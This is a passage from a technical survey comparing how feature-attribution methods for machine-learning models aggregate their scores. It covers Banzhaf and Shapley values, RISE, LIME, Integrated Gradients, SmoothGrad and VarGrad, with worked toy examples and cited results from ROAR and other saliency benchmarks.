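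The Banzhaf value is also less sensitive to errors in the outputs. Lin and colleagues bound the change in the scores as a multiple of the change in the outputs on all masks, measuring both as Euclidean distances. For ten features, the multiple is at most 0.06 for the Banzhaf value, 0.45 for the Shapley value and 3.3 for removal. This advantage depends on how the change in the outputs is measured. If only the largest change in any one output is known, their bound is the same for all three rules.

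These rules can differ on single predictions but agree when their scores are summarised over a whole dataset. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) proves that Shapley and Banzhaf values give the same overall importance in an idealised case, where the model's output never falls when a feature rises and the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The proof relies on the weights summing to one, so it also covers the removal and inclusion rules. Matching dataset-level rankings are therefore weak evidence that the rules agree on any particular input.

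### RISE and the Banzhaf value

RISE averages outputs instead of gains. A feature's score is the expected output over random masks that keep it:

φᵢ = E[ f(x_S) | i ∈ S ]

This is a convex average of outputs, and it has a simple relationship to the Banzhaf value. Suppose each feature stays with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Let aᵢ be the mean output when feature i is kept and bᵢ the mean when it is masked. The Banzhaf value is aᵢ − bᵢ, and the mean over all masks is (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2. Therefore

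aᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ − bᵢ)/2

or, in words, the exact RISE score is the mean output plus half the Banzhaf value. In the running model the mean output is 0.875. Adding half of 1.75 gives 1.75 for x1, and adding half of 0.75 gives 1.25 for x2 and x3.

Since the mean output is the same for every feature, exact RISE and Banzhaf scores always rank features identically, so they get the same results on deletion and insertion tests. But the scores have different meanings. A fourth feature that the model ignored would have a Banzhaf value of 0 but a RISE score of 0.875. Even a feature that lowers the output gets a positive RISE score if the outputs are probabilities.

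In *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) report that RISE scores ranged from 0.016 to 0.023 on one image and from 0.375 to 0.550 on another, so no fixed threshold could separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones. They subtract from each pixel's score the mean output when that pixel is masked, which gives irrelevant pixels an expected score of zero and allows negative scores. With independent binary masks and a keep-probability of 1/2, the corrected score is exactly the Banzhaf value, although they do not use that name.

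### What random sampling does to the scores

An exact RISE map would need every possible mask. Petsiuk and colleagues reduce the number by drawing a coarse 7×7 grid of cells, each kept with probability 1/2, and enlarging it smoothly to 224×224 pixels with a random shift. Even this grid has 2^49 patterns, about 560 trillion. They sampled 4,000 masks for one classifier, VGG16, and 8,000 for ResNet50. With N masks and keep-probability p, the usual estimate is

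φᵢ ≈ (1/(N·p)) · Σₙ f(x masked by mₙ) · mₙ(i)

where mₙ(i) is the value of mask n at pixel i. The divisor N·p is the number of masks that should keep the pixel on average, and the number that actually do varies by chance. The weights therefore sum to one only approximately, and the estimate is only approximately a convex average.

For example, suppose we sample the masks 110, 111, 011 and 000, and the model in the running example returns 1, 4, 0 and 0.

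| Calculation | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact RISE | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Usual estimate, dividing by N·p = 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Dividing by the actual number of masks | 2.5 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Mean when kept minus mean when masked | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

Three masks happened to keep x2, so its weights in the usual estimate sum to 1.5 and it ties with x1. Dividing by the number of masks that actually kept each feature makes each score a convex average again, but it puts x3 above x2. The last row estimates the Banzhaf value from the same masks and puts x2 above x3. Exact RISE and Banzhaf scores rank features identically, but their sampled estimates can rank them differently when they handle chance differences between masks in different ways.

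The correction by Hatakeyama and colleagues does not remove this noise. With a keep-probability of 1/2, their sampling formula equals twice the difference between the usual RISE estimate and the sample's average output. It subtracts the same number from every pixel's score, so when both methods use the same masks, they rank the pixels identically and make the same ranking errors.

Some of the noise appears even if the model gives the same output for every input. With N binary masks that each keep a pixel with probability p, the usual estimate then varies between pixels with a standard deviation of √((1 − p)/(N·p)) times that output, or 1.1% of it for 8,000 masks with p = 1/2. Sampling masks in pairs, where each mask keeps the pixels its partner removes, eliminates this error because exactly half the masks then keep each pixel.

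In real models, a pixel's score also varies with all the other pixels in each mask. In a test on weather models, *GeoXplain* (2026) found that RISE maps from two independent sets of 32 masks had an average correlation of about 0.06, which rose to 0.68 with 1,024 masks. The test covered only nine cases, but it shows that a RISE map from a few dozen masks can be almost entirely noise.

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, used far more masks. They made three maps for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 32,768 masks per map, and judged that the three agreed for only 389 photographs. That share depends heavily on their threshold, which they set at the most common distance between maps, so a large share of photographs was bound to miss it. A goldfish photograph missed the threshold with a keep-probability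 of p = 0.5 but met it with p = 0.1, so the best keep-probability can differ between images.

A low keep-probability can waste masks, though, because a mask that hides everything or nothing does not help to locate important regions (Sakowicz, 2022, *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*). On a 4×4 grid with a keep-probability of 0.05, 44% of masks would hide the whole image. Sakowicz also found that maps from grids with more than 12 cells per side were noisy unless they used more than 10,000 masks.

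### Fitting a model to the outputs

LIME and KernelSHAP both fit an additive model to the outputs. Without LIME's penalty, the fit minimises

Σ_S π(S) · ( b₀ + Σ_{i∈S} bᵢ − f(x_S) )²

The coefficients bᵢ are the scores, b₀ is the predicted output when every feature is masked, and the weighting kernel π(S) sets how much an error on each mask counts. Covert and colleagues show that different kernels reproduce the earlier rules:

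| Kernel | Resulting rule | Scores in the running model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if at most one feature is missing, otherwise 0 | Removal | (4, 3, 3) |
| 1 if at most one feature is present, otherwise 0 | Inclusion | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 for every mask | Banzhaf | (1.75, 0.75, 0.75) |
| (d − 1) / [ C(d,∣S∣) · ∣S∣ · (d − ∣S∣) ] | Shapley | (2, 1, 1) |

Here C(d,|S|) is the number of masks that keep |S| features. The kernel determines where the linear model has to be accurate, much like the choice of perturbations in infidelity.

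The Banzhaf fit gives the input being explained no extra weight. In the running model, its intercept b₀ is −0.75, so it predicts −0.75 + 3.25 = 2.5 for the full input, but the model returns 4. KernelSHAP, the sampled version of the Shapley fit, avoids this error because its infinite weights on the empty and full masks force an exact match there. In the running model, this leaves an error on every other mask. With more features, the Shapley kernel gives much more weight to nearly empty and nearly full masks than to those in between. For ten features, a mask that keeps one has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five.

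LIME's own kernel gives more weight to masks that resemble the original input. In its standard software, as Lin and colleagues describe it, the weight is

π(S) = exp( −(1 − √(|S|/d))² / σ² )

The kernel width σ² is 0.25 for images, 25 for text and 0.75·√d for tables. A very large σ² makes all the weights equal and gives the Banzhaf value, while a very small one puts weight only on the masks closest to the input and gives removal. In the running model, the text setting gives about (1.76, 0.76, 0.76), close to Banzhaf, and the image setting gives (2.32, 1.32, 1.32), which lies between Banzhaf and removal.

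Lin and colleagues found that with 10 to 25 features, all three default settings were almost indistinguishable from the Banzhaf value. With that many features, most masks keep about half of them, and under the image setting such a mask still has 71% of the full input's weight. An unpenalised LIME fit with these defaults therefore mostly describes the model's behaviour on half-masked inputs, even though the "L" stands for "local". Measuring the effect of small removals would require a much narrower kernel. According to *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), the kernel width substantially changes LIME's explanations, and there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing it on real data.

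*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes two ways to apply a kernel. A program can draw masks with probabilities proportional to the kernel, or it can draw them uniformly and multiply each squared error by the kernel. Both methods estimate the same coefficients, but with uniform sampling, a narrow kernel gives most of the sampled masks almost no weight.

### How many model runs each rule needs

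Running the model usually takes most of the computation. Without assumptions about the model, exact Shapley, Banzhaf, RISE and LIME scores for d features all require 2^d model outputs. A table with eight columns needs only 256, so sampling is unnecessary. Larger inputs require sampling, and accuracy then depends on how efficiently the estimator uses each run.

*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) compares three estimators of the Banzhaf value, allowing each 20 model runs per feature. The first draws a separate sample of gains for each feature. The second, maximum sample reuse, uses every mask for every feature, as RISE does, and subtracts the mean output without the feature from the mean output with it. The third, the paper's own Kernel Banzhaf method, fits a linear model to paired masks. The table shows each estimator's median squared error relative to the squared size of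 the true scores.

| Dataset | Features | Separate sampling | Sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| Bank | 16 | 0.0169 | 0.0512 | 0.0012 |
| Communities and Crime | 101 | 0.0123 | 0.0547 | 0.0008 |

Regression was more accurate on all eight of their datasets, typically by a factor of ten or more, because it estimates all the features' effects together. A simple average for one feature is accurate only when the effects of the others balance out by chance. If the model has no interactions, a regression on paired masks recovers the scores exactly once the masks are varied enough, while sample reuse still has random error. Liu and colleagues prove that a number of runs proportional to d·log d is enough for a fixed level of accuracy, with an error that grows as the model departs from additivity. Their tests did not include RISE's large,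 smooth image masks, but the poor results for sample reuse suggest that RISE could also produce more accurate scores from the same masks by fitting a regression.

Differences in the number of masks also complicate older comparisons. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion area of 0.1076 for RISE on ResNet50, against 0.1217 for LIME and 0.1421 for occlusion with a sliding window. RISE used 8,000 masks and LIME used 1,000. LIME also scored superpixels instead of a grid, so the difference between the two could come from the number or shape of the masks as well as the aggregation rule.

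### What replaces a masked feature

Every rule in this section takes f(x_S) as given, but its value depends on what fills the gaps. If the baseline in the running model is (1,0,0) instead of (0,0,0), masking x1 changes nothing, because its replacement equals its original value. The scores become:

| Rule | Baseline (0,0,0) | Baseline (1,0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | (4, 3, 3) | (0, 3, 3) |
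| Include one feature | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Shapley value | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 1.5, 1.5) |
| Banzhaf value | (1.75, 0.75, 0.75) | (0, 1.5, 1.5) |
| RISE | (1.75, 1.25, 1.25) | (1.75, 2.5, 2.5) |

Feature x1 drops from first place to last under every rule except inclusion, where all three features tie at zero. The Shapley scores now sum to 3, because the baseline output is 1. Something similar happens when a black baseline replaces the pixels of a black object.

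Brunke and colleagues found that the choice of replacement for masked pixels changed real RISE maps. They compared black, grey, white and blurred replacements with RISE's usual fill, which is zero after preprocessing and therefore a fixed colour that need not be black. Depending on the replacement, the map of one photograph highlighted more or fewer of the people in it, and the highlighted area in another moved from a bird's left wing to its feet. They used only photographs whose maps agreed across repeated runs, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation.

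Covert and colleagues note that blurring does not fully remove information, because a large, smooth object such as a mountain can remain recognisable. KernelSHAP instead averages the output over values drawn from other examples in the dataset, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a pregnant patient recorded as male. Drawing only values that are plausible given the kept features avoids this, and Covert and colleagues show that only this approach is consistent with the laws of probability and the true distribution of the data. However, those values are hard to estimate, and the approach can credit a feature the model never uses if that feature helps to predict one it does use.

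The way masked features are replaced affects which changes the scores are robust to. Lin and colleagues find that drawing plausible values makes scores less sensitive to changes in how the model treats unrealistic inputs. Someone could exploit such changes to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. But drawing plausible values can also make the scores more sensitive to small changes in the input, because these also change which replacements are plausible.

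## How do gradient methods combine gradients from many points?

Running a model on a masked input gives one number that depends on all the masked features together, whereas one gradient computation gives a value for every feature and so produces a complete saliency map. Most gradient methods still compute gradients at many points, because of saturation, noise and interactions between features. They differ in where they place the points and in whether they average the gradients, average their squares or take their variance.

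In the formulas below, gᵢ(z) is the derivative of the output with respect to feature i at the point z.

### Averaging along a path

The plain gradient uses only the input itself:

φᵢ = gᵢ(x)

Gradient times input multiplies this by the value of the feature:

φᵢ = xᵢ · gᵢ(x)

Multiplying a feature's gradient by its value xᵢ estimates how far the output would fall if the feature were set to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. With a nonzero baseline x′, the gradient is multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ instead. In the running model f = x1 + 3·x1·x2·x3, the three derivatives are 1 + 3·x2·x3, 3·x1·x3 and 3·x1·x2. At (1,1,1), the gradient alone and the gradient times the input both give (4, 3, 3).

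Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the straight line from the baseline:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

A program approximates the integral in four steps:

1. Place k evenly spaced points on the line from x′ to x.
2. Compute the gradient at each point.
3. Average the k gradients, feature by feature.
4. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

At the point (α, α, α), the model in the running example has derivatives 1 + 3α², 3α² and 3α². Their averages from α = 0 to α = 1 are 2, 1 and 1. Each feature moves by 1, so these averages are also the final scores.

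The placement of the points matters when there are few of them. Hooker and colleagues used 25 points, with the last at the input. In the running model, this gives x2 a score of 1.06, and the three scores sum to 4.18 instead of 4. Using the midpoints of 25 equal intervals gives x2 a score of 0.9996 with the same amount of computation. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used midpoints and increased the number of points from 300 to as many as 30,000 per image, until the scores summed to within 1% of the change in output.

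The saturating function from the first section, which equals min(x, 1), shows the effect of averaging gradients along a path. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give 0. On the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope, 1/2, by the distance, 2, to get a score of 1, which is the full change in output. Potts shows the same contrast in a toy implementation, but his code computes the points on the path as (x′ + α)·(x − x′). This matches the formula for his baseline of zero but is wrong for most other baselines.

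On real classifiers, averaging gradients along the path also tends to rank pixels better than gradient times input. In *Distilled Gradient Aggregation*, Jeon, Jeong and Choi removed pixels in order of importance, highest first, and measured how well each classifier still performed, so a lower result means a better ranking. Integrated Gradients scored 0.036, 0.038 and 0.066 on three networks, and gradient times input scored 0.045, 0.050 and 0.105.

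Expected Gradients averages over baselines as well as over the line:

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

Here x′ is a random example from the training data and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Each gradient can use a new baseline, so averaging over baselines need not add computation, but it does change the scores. In the running model, Integrated Gradients gives (2, 1, 1) from the baseline (0,0,0) and (0, 1.5, 1.5) from (1,0,0). If both baselines are equally likely, Expected Gradients gives (1, 1.25, 1.25), so x1 ranks last instead of first, as it did from (0,0,0).

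Giving every baseline equal weight assumes that all are equally suitable. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) compares equal weights with weights that favour better baselines, using six baselines and noisy copies of the input on seven image classifiers. On its Overlap measure, the weighted version did better than SmoothGrad on all seven classifiers, while the equally weighted version did worse than SmoothGrad on four.

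### Averages, squares and variances over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad all start from the same measurements. A program adds independent Gaussian noise εₖ with standard deviation σ to the input n times and computes the gradient at each noisy copy. Only the last step differs:

SmoothGrad: φᵢ = ḡᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)

SmoothGrad-Squared: φᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)²

VarGrad: φᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ( gᵢ(x + εₖ) − ḡᵢ )²

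*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines SmoothGrad and VarGrad for any underlying saliency map, so they can combine not only plain gradients but also other scores, such as Integrated Gradients, computed on noisy copies of the input.

A SmoothGrad-Squared score is the VarGrad score plus the square of the SmoothGrad score, because a mean of squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean. The table gives the exact scores, without sampling error, for both worked examples. The noise has σ = 0.1 in the running model and σ = 1 in the saturating one.

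| Rule | Running model at (1,1,1) | min(x, 1) at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 3, 3) | 0 |
| Gradient times input | (4, 3, 3) | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 1, 1) | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | (4, 3, 3) | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | (16.18, 9.18, 9.18) | 0.16 |
| VarGrad | (0.18, 0.18, 0.18) | 0.13 |

SmoothGrad leaves the gradient of the running model unchanged at any noise level, because the noise in each feature is independent of the noise in the others and averages out when the features are multiplied. Averaging over noise therefore doesn't fix the double counting of the interaction. In the saturating example, SmoothGrad detects the slope only because 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1 when σ = 1. With σ = 0.2, fewer than one in a million would. Even with σ = 1, about 7% of maps made from 15 copies would include no copy below 1 and give a score of 0.

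VarGrad gives all three features of the running model the same score, although x1 makes a contribution of its own. That contribution adds a constant 1 to the derivative, and a constant has no variance. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, prove the general result with a Taylor series: VarGrad depends on how the gradient changes near the input and not on the gradient itself. For small noise, the score is approximately

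φᵢ ≈ σ² · Σⱼ (∂gᵢ/∂xⱼ)²

VarGrad scores features by how much their gradients vary, which, taken literally, makes it a poor measure of importance. In the model 100·x1 + x2·x3, it gives x1 a score of zero because x1's gradient is constant, but it gives x2 and x3 positive scores. VarGrad can measure importance only if the features that matter to a network are also those whose gradients vary.

Seo and colleagues also conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, since their series contains the original gradient plus higher derivatives and no smoothing term. Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad as the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is averaged over the noise. The two descriptions are compatible because the higher derivatives produce the smoothing. For the ripple 0.01·sin(1000x) from the first section, the first higher-derivative term is −(1000σ)²/2 times the gradient,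 which matches the first term after the 1 in the series for the damping factor e^(−(1000σ)²/2). Sarpong and Commey's survey also applies its description to VarGrad, but this cannot be right, because smoothing a linear model leaves its slope unchanged and VarGrad is zero for every linear model.

VarGrad has a clear meaning as a measure of uncertainty in the SmoothGrad average. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes this average, taken over a finite sample, from its expected value. With n copies, the two typically differ by √(VarGrad/n), which is about 0.11 for each score in the running model with 15 copies.

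### When positive and negative gradients cancel

The next table shows what the three rules do with a pair of gradients for one feature.

| Gradients | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| +2, +2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| −2, −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| +4, 0 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

In the first row the gradients cancel, so SmoothGrad scores the feature as irrelevant, which can be a serious mistake. Suppose a pixel has the value that the model responds to most strongly, as in f = 1 − (x − 1)² at x = 1. Any change lowers the output, and setting the pixel to zero lowers it from 1 to 0. The slope is positive just below x = 1 and negative just above it, so SmoothGrad gives 0. SmoothGrad-Squared gives 4σ², and Integrated Gradients from the baseline 0 gives 1, the full change in output.

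Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a general version of this problem. When the noise is symmetric about the input, the average gradient captures only the part of the model that is antisymmetric about that point, such as a steady rise, and misses symmetric parts, such as a peak. They also prove that the sign of the average gradient along a path can depend on how far the path extends. They recommend squared gradients unless the method is designed to use their sign.

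But cancellation also lets SmoothGrad remove the tiny ripple, whose derivative swings between +10 and −10. Over several waves, the mean square of that derivative is about 50. A feature with a steady slope of 4 gets only 16, so SmoothGrad-Squared would rank the ripple above it. VarGrad would give the ripple about 50 and the steady feature 0. Cancellation therefore helps a map when the opposing slopes belong to a tiny change in output and harms it when they belong to a large one, but we can't tell which is the case from the gradients at the noisy copies alone.

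Squaring the gradients discards the direction of the effect, so a user can't tell a word that supports a classification from a word that counts against it. It also changes the scale, so doubling the model's output doubles SmoothGrad scores but quadruples SmoothGrad-Squared scores. Squaring also gives large gradients more weight, so gradients of +4 and 0 score twice as much as +2 and +2, even though both pairs average +2. The squared scores can rank features but do not predict changes in output, so infidelity is the wrong test for them.

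The result also depends on whether the gradients are squared before or after averaging. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes SmoothGrad-Squared as the square of SmoothGrad, which means averaging first. The gradients +2 and −2 then cancel and give 0, whereas the formula above squares them first and gives 4.

### The ROAR experiment

SmoothGrad-Squared was the default in SmoothGrad's public code but had no published description when Hooker and colleagues included it in their 2018 experiment with ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on photographs from ImageNet, Food-101 and Birdsnap, a bird dataset.

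They began with three single estimates: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and Guided Backprop, a modified gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. They then applied SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad to each, with 15 noisy copies, and also squared the single estimates without adding noise. In total, they evaluated 18 estimators and retrained five models for each at every level of removal.

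The table shows the percentage accuracy of the retrained models after removal of the 90% of pixels with the highest scores. Lower accuracy means a better map. All the methods listed except Integrated Gradients use the plain gradient.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
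| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The methods split the same way on ImageNet. Accuracy was 63.53% for the random ranking, 66.75% for the gradient and 68.20% for Integrated Gradients, but 11.09% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% for VarGrad.

The single estimates did worse than random almost everywhere. Guided Backprop was a minor exception, beating the random ranking by up to 1.6 points when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad required 15 times the computation and made the gradient and Integrated Gradients worse. It improved Guided Backprop on Birdsnap, from 59.76% to 47.71%, but that was still worse than random.

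The advantage of the squared maps grew as more pixels were removed. On Food-101, SmoothGrad-Squared was 1.4 points better than random at 10% removal and 60 points better at 90%. Squaring a single estimate, which ranks pixels exactly as its absolute value does, did only slightly better than random. Neither squaring nor averaging alone explains the success of SmoothGrad-Squared.

### Why did the squares do so well?

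Hooker and colleagues explained why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did about equally well. The two rules are nearly the same when the average gradient is close to zero, and for many images the average appeared to be small compared with the mean square. This also fits the idea that gradients of opposite sign cancel in SmoothGrad but not when they are squared before averaging. Hooker and colleagues left to future work the question of why this should make the squared maps more accurate.

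Cancellation does not fully explain why SmoothGrad failed, however. If it had removed the useful information, SmoothGrad's ranking would have performed about as well as a random one. It performed far worse, so the ranking must have contained a great deal of information that made its ROAR result worse.

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they kept the top-scored pixels and removed the rest. On Birdsnap, a model retrained on the top 10% of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad reached 64.64% accuracy. A model retrained on the bottom 10%, left after removing the top 90%, reached 65.02%, while a random 10% gave about 38%. Both ends of the SmoothGrad ranking were therefore much more informative than randomly chosen pixels. The top 10% under SmoothGrad-Squared gave only 55.32%, so averaging the gradients did better on this test than averaging their squares. Hooker and colleagues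 gave the reverse experiment little weight because it separated the methods less well overall.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, explain why the lowest-scoring pixels in a signed ranking can be so informative. ROAR removes pixels from the most positive score down, so pixels with strongly negative scores remain. Suppose stripes are evidence for "tiger" but stronger evidence for "zebra". Stripes in a tiger photograph may get negative scores because they also make "zebra" more likely. ROAR then erases the stripes from the zebras but leaves them on the tigers, so the retrained model can recognise tigers by their stripes alone. Cai and colleagues prove that under these conditions, removal makes the shared feature more informative about the class.

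They also reproduced the original failure on three smaller image datasets, where the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random under ROAR. When they kept the top-scored pixels instead of removing them, Integrated Gradients consistently came first. Their results explain why signed maps failed, but they did not test SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, so the results don't show that the lead of squared maps is justified.

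Signs therefore cause two separate problems. Gradients can cancel when the method averages them, and only squaring them or taking their absolute values beforehand prevents this. Negative scores can also end up at the bottom of the ranking, but dropping the sign after averaging is enough to fix that. The main ROAR results include no SmoothGrad map with its sign dropped after averaging, so they cannot separate the two problems. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) reports this comparison. It masked pixels on CT scans, both from the most important down and from the least important up, and used the area between the two accuracy curves as its score. The table gives this area multiplied by ten.

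| Method | Original scores | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Expected Gradients | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 4.9 |

SmoothGrad performed almost as well as SmoothGrad-Squared once the sign was dropped after averaging, so cancellation between positive and negative gradients did very little harm on these scans. Most of the benefit came from treating pixels with strongly negative gradients as important. Averaging over noise added less.

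The shape of the removed area is another possible reason for the ROAR result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, whereas the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Removing a solid region destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. The retrained model may also have learned from the pattern of missing pixels, as Rong and colleagues found for a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients. Both effects would change the retrained model's accuracy even if the maps were equally faithful to the original model.

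### Tests that leave the model alone

Arras and colleagues tested saliency maps without removing parts of the input. They trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and checked whether the map for the answer marked the right object. For 39,761 simple questions, they measured the share of the total score that fell on the object. They also measured what share of the n highest-scored pixels lay on the object, where n is the number of pixels in the object.

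| Method | Share of total score | Share of top pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |

VarGrad had no advantage over SmoothGrad here, and Integrated Gradients beat both. Arras and colleagues attribute the conflict with ROAR to ROAR changing both the images and the model. The baseline may also have contributed. They used a grey baseline that matched the background of the scenes. With a black baseline, like the one in the ROAR experiment, both Integrated Gradients scores fell to 0.27.

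One study compared SmoothGrad with and without squaring the gradients, making every map non-negative before scoring it. The squared version did better on the share of the total score, and the unsquared version did better on the share of top pixels. This agrees with the CT result that squaring before averaging makes little difference to the ranking once the sign is removed from the final map.

The figures for SmoothGrad and VarGrad are optimistic, because Arras and colleagues chose the noise level and number of copies that scored best on this same test. With settings closer to the usual advice (at most 100 copies and a noise level of at least 0.10), both methods would have lost at least 0.10 of the total score and done little better than a single gradient. The test also relies on the network basing its answers on the object in question. The network's 98.2% accuracy on these questions and the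 images' plain grey backgrounds make this likely, but do not guarantee it for every image.

Adebayo and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which the model relies on the background. They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal. They used an index of visual similarity to compare each saliency map with two ideal maps. The first marks the whole background equally, and the second weights the background by the method's own map of the same scene without the animal.

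| Ideal map | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole background | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| Weighted background | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The squared and variance maps ranked last of 15 methods in the first comparison but first in the second. Squaring concentrates a map on a few large values, so the map will not resemble a uniform background even if all those values are in the right place. The second comparison accounts for this, but it partly measures a method's self-consistency. Neither result shows that one rule described the classifier better than another.

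Deletion tests also favour squaring, but by a much smaller margin than ROAR does. On ImageNet, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that squaring lowered the deletion area from 0.179 to 0.157 for SmoothGrad and from 0.204 to 0.187 for Integrated Gradients, and both improvements were statistically significant. However, their unsquared rankings used negated gradients, so they did not compare squaring with the usual form of either method.

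### Signs along the path

Signs can also cause problems for Integrated Gradients. Cai and colleagues found that its rankings were almost indistinguishable from random on SwinT, a transformer trained on ImageNet, although it had worked on a convolutional network. They suggest two possible causes, a long saturated stretch of the path and cancellation between features. Their example of cancellation is f = (x1 − x2)² at (1,1) with baseline (0,0). The derivatives are zero everywhere on the straight line from the baseline to the input, so both features score 0, although changing either one alone would change the output.

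Adding noise to the points on the path restored the method's performance on SwinT, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the noise revealing interactions. But noise would not reveal the interaction in their own example, because the derivative for x1 at a noisy point is 2(ε₁ − ε₂), which still averages to zero. Squaring the derivatives before averaging would reveal it, since their mean square is 8σ². The recovery on SwinT may therefore have more to do with saturation or ordinary noise.

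A newer family of path methods drops the sign of each gradient but keeps the sign of the change in output. One of them, IDGI, divides the change in output over each step of the path among the features in proportion to their squared gradients:

φᵢ = Σₖ Δfₖ · gᵢₖ² / Σⱼ gⱼₖ²

Δfₖ is the change in output over step k, and gᵢₖ is the derivative for feature i at that step. In the running model, the scores are about (2.50, 0.75, 0.75). They still sum to 4, but x1's score is higher than under Integrated Gradients because its derivative is the largest at every point.

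*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that IDGI and its own method, ERIG, both of which ignore the sign of each gradient, were consistently the most faithful and stable of the path methods it tested. Restoring the signs in ERIG, with everything else unchanged, removed the advantage. The signed version gave a cleaner map because cancellation mostly removed scores from outside the object, but this map described the model less accurately because the model's output also responded to changes in those regions.

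These results come from image classifiers, where the sign of a single pixel's gradient may be mostly noise. The same rule makes an obvious error on f = 2·x1 − x2, where the gradient signs are stable. At (1,1) with baseline (0,0), Integrated Gradients gives the correct scores (2, −1), but IDGI gives (0.8, 0.2), so x2 gets a positive score even though it lowers the output.

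## How are channels, layers and signs merged into one map?

A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, so a gradient method computes three values for each pixel. Inside a convolutional network, one location can have hundreds of values, each from a different feature map (a grid that records where the network detected a particular pattern). A heatmap needs one number per location, so a second aggregation rule must merge these values.

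### Merging colour channels

Suppose the gradients for two colour channels of a pixel are +3 and −3. The table shows how four common rules merge the values in this pair and in two others. When applied to gradients, each rule also measures the effect of a particular kind of small colour change.

| Rule | (+3, −3) | (+3, +3) | (+3, 0) | Colour change whose effect it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
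| Sum | 0 | 6 | 3 | the same change in both channels |
| Absolute sum | 6 | 6 | 3 | an equal-sized change in each channel, in whichever direction raises the output |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 3 | 3 | a change in the most influential channel alone |
| Euclidean norm | 4.24 | 4.24 | 3 | the most effective change of a fixed overall length |

If a pixel's gradients in two channels are +3 and −3, they sum to zero because raising both channels equally has no effect on the output. But raising the first channel by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.06, so the pixel matters to a model that responds to colour.

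In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) used the pointing game to compare two of these rules. The game counts how often a map's highest point lands on the named object. At each rule's best layer, the largest absolute gradient scored 83.9% on ResNet50 and 86.6% on VGG16, while the summed gradient scored 80.0% and 76.8%.

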